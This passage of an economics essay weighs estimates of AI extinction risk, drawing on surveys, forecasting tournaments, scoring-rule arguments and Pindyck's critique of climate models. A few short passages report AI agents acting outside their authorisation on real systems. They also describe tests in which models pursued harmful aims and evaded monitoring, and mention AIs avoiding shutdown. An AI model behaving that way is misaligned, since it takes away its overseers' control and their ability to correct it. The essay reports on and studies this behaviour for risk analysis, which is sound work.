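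The method is difficult to apply to AI because it assumes that engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption suits AI poorly, because AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that a modern AI system also does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates, and that it may develop new failure modes on its own.

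Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method to deal with this. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can do in the world. They trace how each might lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A report card combines the results. This makes the estimates partly checkable, since a critic can find the assumption she disagrees with. But where there are no data, the choice of band is still a judgement.

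*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims for more definite numbers. It divides each scenario into a sequence of events and estimates their probabilities through a modified Delphi process. In the standard version, experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and then revise their own. The researchers hope to cover loss of control, but they began with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from the harm attackers would do without AI, then uses AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how much AI would increase that harm. Attackers break into computers every day, so the modellers have a baseline, but none exists for human extinction. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative.

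Evidence about how AI systems behave has also grown. In 2026 AI agents acted outside their authorisation on real computer systems, and researchers now test for deception and dangerous capabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines several tests that are cheap to run into a single score. The score had a correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect correlation) with how often AI models failed in longer simulations in which they pursued harmful aims and evaded monitoring. Other researchers can repeat such tests, so the results have the checkable basis that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But the tests measure misbehaviour only in contained simulations. Incidents on real systems do not have that limitation, but calculating a rate from them requires knowing how often agents had the same opportunity and did nothing wrong.

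Experts still disagree about what this implies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported no agreement on how likely loss of control is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described its assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It treats the test results as early evidence about particular capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It adds that people might deliberately release a dangerous system or gradually lose influence to AI. Tests of a single model's behaviour could easily miss both.

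The new evidence weakens the third premise for the early steps towards a catastrophe, but not for extinction as a whole. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for each step and got about 5%. If everyone became certain that people can build the systems he describes and have strong incentives to do so, and his other numbers stayed the same, the product would rise to about 10%. If it also became clear that safe systems are much harder to build, the product would be 25%, and after a trillion dollars of damage it would be 38%. Almost all the remaining uncertainty would be about whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power, which Carlsmith put at 40%. Each earlier failure is a reason to raise that 40%, but no test or incident has given a frequency from which to calculate by how much. An economist would still need the probability that people who had lost control of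 AI would also die.

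## What forecasters and experts say the probability is

Economists can take an extinction probability from surveys and forecasting tournaments, as Jones did for his benchmark of 1% over two decades. Experts' estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. Large groups have less extreme medians, but their members' estimates still differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

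### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for participants to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's predictions. The hope, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was that the experts' knowledge of their subjects and the superforecasters' skill at forecasting would lead them to converge on good estimates.

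The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The two groups did not converge on AI, and few people changed their minds after months of argument.

The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The second figure is 48 times the first, while the AI experts' median is only eight times the superforecasters' median.

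The organisers also asked about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median probability of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Dividing the extinction medians by these is crude, but it suggests that the AI experts expected about one in four such catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in six. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

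In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, summarises the project. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, was 20%. The sceptics' median was 0.12%, about 170 times lower. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the size of this gap is little evidence of how much experts in general disagree, but it makes the project a hard test of whether discussion can close such a gap.

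The participants looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find evidence of dangerous capabilities. They expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of such collaboration.

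The two groups were much closer on a broader question with a longer horizon, which was whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take. The timing matters a great deal to an economist because, at a discount rate of 2%, welfare 300 years from now has about a four-hundredth of the weight of welfare today. Two people who agree on the probability of harm over the next thousand years could still give a model very different inputs if they disagree about when it would come.

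### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had published in six leading conferences and journals. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in their wording about the cause and the date.

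| Cause in the question | Time limit | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | none | 10% |
| Future AI advances | the next 100 years | 5% |

The median answer researchers gave for the chance of AI wiping out humanity was 5%, which means only that about half the respondents answered 5% or less. Newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called 5% the mean, but the mean on the first question was 16.2% because some people gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to that question ran from 0% to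 70%.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the first question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the lower quartile at 1%. In the earlier example, Jones's planner would adopt the AI at the lower quartile but refuse it at the median.

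The median doubled between the two surveys, but opinion probably moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median reaches 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% answered 10% or more, depending on the question, so that share had to rise by at most ten percentage points for the median to double. The mean rose by only about two percentage points from 2023 to 2024.

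AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers in 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. If about half of those who replied gave a probability of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because nobody knows what the other nine-tenths would have answered. The real bias is unlikely to be so large, but its direction is unclear. Worried people may be more willing to fill in a survey about the future of AI, but the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies were underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the survey samples from.

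Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the robustness of the method. The 2023 survey added four conferences and journals to the original two, and researchers from the new ones had similar opinions. That makes the choice of venues less of a worry, though it doesn't show who ignored the invitation. Economic models need something close to an exact percentage, but Grace said, in remarks quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, that the general belief in a risk that is not minuscule is more telling than the exact percentage.

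### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies cover outcomes far less severe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. However, a loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

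In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found it very plausible and another third somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. An economist can't put "very plausible" into a formula, and two people who choose the phrase may have very different probabilities in mind.

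The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave figures between 60% and 80%, while others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. They effectively accept the objection's third premise, and a median leaves them out because they give no number.

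People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which would leave about four years. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and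 that Palisade says they are not representative.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, also thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable. He said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Others think the alarm is unjustified. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, for example, doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement without people, and in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) he calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

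These one-time probabilities cover very different periods, so the table spreads each one evenly over its period for comparison with the yearly rates in Jones's first model.

| Estimate | Outcome | One-time probability | Years covered | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 0.38% | 78 | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | 3% | 78 | 0.04% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 100 | 0.05% |
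| Summit attendees, 2026 | extinction or disempowerment | 25% | 74 | 0.4% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | extinction | over 10% | 10 | over 1% |

Only Hubinger's estimate reaches the 1% a year that Jones used as his lower value, and it is more than 200 times the superforecasters' rate. These rates are only a rough guide because they assume the risk is the same every year, which few forecasters would expect.

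### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction unless something also killed the survivors. The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who answers 10% might put the chance of extinction alone at 9% or at 1%. Jones's planner assigns a welfare of zero to extinction, but people who had lost power over their future might still live good lives, or very bad ones, so an economist can't simply use the survey's 10% as δ.

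Forecasters may also make different assumptions about what governments will do. A commenter on Hanania's essay suggested that some optimistic forecasts assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, using those forecasts to argue against restrictions would be circular. Models of safety spending need the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything, which none of the questions above covered.

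Clearer wording would remove some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. The tournament specified both the outcome and the date, and the superforecasters' median estimate was still an eighth of the AI experts'.

Another possibility is that people are largely guessing. If so, their answers to related questions should often be inconsistent, as two medians in the 2023 survey were. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% from losing control of AI, but only 5% from AI advances in general. The first shouldn't be higher than the second, because losing control is one of the ways that AI advances could cause these outcomes. Different people answered each question, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

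A second comparison is less clear. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with extinction as the example. A larger share gave at least 10% on each question about extinction or disempowerment. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* pointed out that these answers would be consistent if some respondents thought severe disempowerment would be good. That seems unlikely to explain many answers, though some respondents may consider disempowerment less than extremely bad.

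Researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive are even harder to reconcile. In the December 2024 survey, the median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for automating every occupation was 2098. The 56-year gap is surprising because occupations consist mostly of tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers are not sure why it is so large.

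A guess should also be easy to shift by changing the answer scale. In the "1 in X" experiment, the public's median fell 600,000-fold. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers and superforecasters, changing only the scale, would show how firmly they hold their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median in the 40–60% band on a question very close to one on which AI researchers had a median of 5%. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from bands instead of writing a number, and answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the scale.

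Firm beliefs should also stay roughly the same when people answer again, unless they have learned something new. The median answer to the first AI Impacts question was the same in 2022 and 2023, but individuals can change their answers in both directions without moving the median, so a test has to question the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey that compared the same 49 researchers' forecasts of AI capabilities over three years. A similar study of extinction estimates could repeat the question after a few weeks, before much new evidence had arrived.

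However, steady answers would not prove that anyone knows the probability. Kauk asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question, five times at each setting. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models may agree mainly because they learned from the same published estimates, and people who have read those estimates could agree for the same reason.

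One side may also be right, and each has an explanation for why the other would be wrong. Those who worry can cite *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid being switched off. Sceptics can cite Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it.

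The 2023 project counts against the first explanation, at least for the sceptics who took part, since they spent weeks on the opposing arguments and barely changed their estimates. It does not rule out the second, because the worried participants barely changed theirs either. People who have thought hard about the subject seem to disagree because they began with different expectations about how fast technology changes the world and how well societies cope. The superforecasters' record of accuracy supports their judgement, but it comes from questions that were settled within months or a few years.

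## Can skill at forecasting rare disasters be tested?

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, so a single forecast reveals little about her skill. To grade many forecasts together, researchers use a scoring rule, which assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score is (f − x)², where f is the probability she gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to whatever actually happened. Lower is better for both scores. The table shows the penalties for three forecasts of a disaster.

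| Forecast | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Log, no disaster | Log, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

The Brier score never exceeds 1, so if the disaster happens, it penalises a forecast of 1 in a million hardly more than a forecast of 1%. The log score penalises the 1-in-a-million forecast three times as much as the 1% forecast, and its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite.

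Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 30%. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.21 if she reports 30%, and 0.25 if she reports either 10% or 50%. If the penalty were just the distance between the forecast and the outcome, her expected penalty would be lower if she reported zero (0.30) than if she reported 30% (0.42).

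### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no scoring rule can reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict two different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a true probability of 1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a 95% chance of detecting F's greater accuracy would require about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

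Narayanan and Kapoor estimate the number of forecasts needed by comparing F's average advantage with the effect of luck. If G's floor is ε, she is wrong about only a fraction ε of the events, and not by much, so F's average advantage is tiny. It is roughly proportional to ε² for the log score and ε³ for the Brier score. Luck has a much larger effect, and they put the variance of the scores at about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed depends on the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, that means a hundred million forecasts for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether she systematically overestimates rare risks.

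Most of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events. If they answered the same questions, they would give identical answers whenever the true probability was above 1%, and luck on those questions would affect both equally. (The calculation that follows is added here and does not come from their essay.) Under the log score, F's average advantage per question is about ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about ε²/4, which is 0.000025 instead of 0.1. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of questions has to be about

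1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8/ε²,

or 108,000. The same method gives about 81,000 for the Brier score. An organiser could reduce these numbers further by asking only about rare events, since the other 99% of the questions do nothing to separate F from G.

| Questions | Needed with the log score | Needed with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events for F and G, all probabilities | 100 million | 1 trillion |
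| Same events, all probabilities | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A forecaster who exaggerates more than G is easier to detect. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that almost never happen, and none happens. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing no events would have been 0.99^300, or about 5%, so her record is good evidence that she overestimates such risks. Smaller probabilities need more events, roughly three divided by the probability. Testing forecasts of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, would take about 800 events.

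According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck on ordinary subjects, and collecting enough of them took nine months. A test on rare events would need several hundred, which would take longer to collect. The events would also have to be unrelated, because a hundred questions about banks failing in the same financial crisis are closer to one question than to a hundred. An organisation willing to wait could still run such a test with dam failures, coups and bank collapses.

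A test of skill at forecasting rare disasters could not include human extinction, so someone would have to decide whether skill at forecasting dam failures carries over to AI. This is the reference class problem again. A good record on rare disasters would be more relevant than a good record on elections, since it would at least show that a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a much smaller one. But it would not show that the forecaster understands what an AI more capable than people would do.

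### Whether scoring rewards high estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. The penalty for giving a rare event too high a probability is usually very small. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should report the higher end of her range.

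This does not follow. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her overall probability for the event should be the weighted mean of the two figures, 1.09%. Her expected log penalty is 0.060 if she reports that mean, 0.076 if she reports 0.1%, and 0.129 if she reports 10%. The asymmetry that worries Narayanan and Kapoor is real, but this calculation already includes the rare occasions when a high forecast scores better, and they don't make up for the small extra penalties on the many occasions when the event doesn't happen.

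Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the forecaster's true belief might be closer to the median. The median here is 0.1%, and the mean is eleven times higher. They are right that a small chance of a large risk can dominate an estimate, but that is hardly a fault in the scoring. Expected welfare in Jones's adoption model changes in proportion to the extinction probability, so a planner who is unsure of that probability needs the mean too.

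A question about extinction itself creates the opposite incentive. If people die out, nobody will be left to impose the penalty, so a forecaster who cares only about her score should report a probability of zero.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to reward effort on questions that nobody can settle. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question and report honestly, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same.

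Forecasters could also agree on an answer without doing careful research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win the prize.

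To test the method, the researchers recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. Participants predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive bonuses based on accuracy, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or on chance. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the chance group. On a second measure, which took account of how unsure each person was, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the chance group.

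The experiment shows that the method can motivate about as much effort as ordinary scoring on questions where effort helps. For example, looking up the current oil price helped people estimate both the true answer and the panel's answer. In the researchers' mathematical model, each forecaster's evidence is correct on average and gets more precise with effort. If everyone's evidence were wrong in the same direction, they would all move towards the same wrong answer and still be rewarded.

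Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more effort may not make estimates of AI extinction risk more accurate. They add that the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, and that its published medians now make this easy for future forecasters. Later estimates could therefore converge without anyone having learned anything. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for such questions. They argue that even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be very large. That is a good reason to use it for questions about next year's safety measures, but it is not evidence for an extinction probability.

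### Forecasts over decades

There is some evidence that people can forecast world events 25 years ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely borders were to change.

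Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other participants (lower is better). They also beat a formula that used the rate at which countries had gone nuclear as its forecast, even though the formula relied on figures that nobody could have known at the time. Their advantage did not come just from raising more alarms, because when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. But specialists in border disputes did no better than other participants, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

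Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much from this. The samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The answer scale also had steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters had to round a 1% risk down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of the answers. Such a scale can't test skill at forecasting the small probabilities that matter for extinction.

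The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and non-specialists gave 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists got better scores. But if a nuclear war had occurred in the first ten years, the specialists would have done worse than the non-specialists on both scoring rules, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues call it a logical truth that an unexpected catastrophe will damage the reputation of whichever group had dismissed it more firmly. They recommend log scoring for such risks because it more heavily penalizes giving a low probability to a catastrophe that then happens.

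The 25 years without a nuclear attack are very weak evidence in the specialists' favour. Their 11% forecast implied an 89% chance of no attack, while the non-specialists' 18% implied an 82% chance. The absence of an attack therefore shifts the odds towards the specialists by a factor of only about 1.09.

By the same arithmetic, forecasts of AI extinction are even harder to test. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts, 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, imply survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%. Survival to 2100 would therefore favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be left to observe it, so waiting will never settle which group was right.

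### The tournament's first results

Forecasters can still test each other on questions that resolve sooner. The 2022 tournament asked 172 questions, and 38 had known answers by mid-2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models in competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

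| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Earlier contests had shown the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts of AI test results that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did best.

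These results distinguish the groups far better than survival to 2100 could. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios in all four rows gives about 65, but the real factor must be well below that, because anyone who expected slow progress in general would have missed all four.

However, the experts' advantage was limited to AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. They expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Narayanan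 and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who insisted on trusting one group's extinction estimates should choose the forecasting specialists, because past research found that subject experts did worse. The tournament's results so far do not support that preference.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower probabilities of extinction, economists would have had some reason to prefer those figures. The comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it used only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons. For now, though, economists can't use a forecaster's short-run record to judge whether her extinction estimate is too high or too low.

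The superforecasters' errors about AI give a reason to doubt their 0.38% estimate, if they chose a low figure partly because they expected slow progress. How far they should raise it is less clear, because someone who misjudged when AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that people would keep control of it. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, it will be strong evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would advance, but both groups will still have to guess how likely it is to kill everyone.

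## Robert Pindyck's critique of climate models as a precedent

Economists argued about guessed inputs in climate policy a decade before they began to model AI risk. The US government was using computer models to decide how much it was worth paying to prevent distant harm from climate change, and Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thought the results had almost no basis. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) wrote that economists had learned "very little" from the models, which he called "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". His criticism resembles the objection to AI models, but the replacement he proposed relies on probabilities that nobody can measure.

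### How a climate model produces a price on carbon

An integrated assessment model combines a climate model with an economic one. Economists use these models mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A government that taxes each ton at this amount makes people who burn fuel pay for the damage they do to others. Estimating the social cost of carbon takes six steps.

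1. Project how fast the world economy will grow and how much carbon dioxide it will emit.
2. Calculate how much of the gas builds up in the atmosphere.
3. Calculate how much the planet warms as a result.
4. Convert the warming into lost output, using an equation called a damage function. The loss includes deaths, social unrest and ruined ecosystems as well as failed harvests, so the modeller has to put a price on all of them.
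5. Add one ton to this year's emissions, repeat the earlier steps, and find the difference in output for every later year.
6. Discount these differences and add them up.

The US government relied on three models. William Nordhaus of Yale built DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), Chris Hope built PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), and Richard Tol developed FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution). *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (Metcalf and Stock, 2015) describes how a government working group combined them. The group ran each model under five economic scenarios, with 10,000 random values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, for a total of 150,000 runs at each discount rate. At a rate of 3%, the 2010 averages were $28 a ton for DICE, $30 for PAGE and $6 for FUND. The group gave the models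 equal weight and settled on $21. Newer versions of the models raised this to $33 in 2013.

### Pindyck's charges

The discount rate has a huge effect on the result. Economists often calculate it as

R = ρ + γg,

where ρ is the rate at which society discounts welfare simply because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is the risk aversion coefficient from Jones's model. The last term is there because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are richer. Nordhaus chose 1.5% for ρ and 2 for γ, to match the returns people get in financial markets. If consumption grows by 2% a year, R is 5.5%. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, thought it unethical to count people's welfare for less because they are born later. He set ρ close to zero and γ at 1, which makes R about 2%.

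At a discount rate of 5.5%, $100 of damage a century from now is worth 41 cents today, and at 2% it is worth $13.50. Nordhaus estimated a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less, while Stern's conclusions implied more than $200. Pindyck argues that each would have got roughly the other's answer with the other's assumptions. He doesn't think economists can settle which assumptions are right, because ρ depends on how much policymakers care about future generations. A modeller who wants a high or low carbon price can therefore choose a discount rate that produces it, and obtain "almost any result one desires".

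Climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air, is also uncertain. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C, but warming causes further warming, for example by melting ice and exposing darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. If f is the total strength of the feedbacks, climate sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − f). It is 3°C when f is 0.6, 4°C when f is 0.7 and 6°C when f is 0.8, so a modest error in f can cause a large error in climate sensitivity. The working group used a formula that assumes f follows a bell curve, and Pindyck objects that nobody knows whether it does. He accepts, however, that climate scientists have real findings to draw on when they argue about the probabilities.

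He thinks economists have nothing comparable for the damage function. The one in DICE is

L = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where T is the warming in degrees, L is the share of output that remains, and π₁ and π₂ are numbers the modeller chooses. Modellers usually pick values that give a loss of 1% or 2% at 2°C and slightly more at 3°C or 4°C, because most economists expect losses of about that size. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but the IPCC had taken its figures from a survey of models like his.

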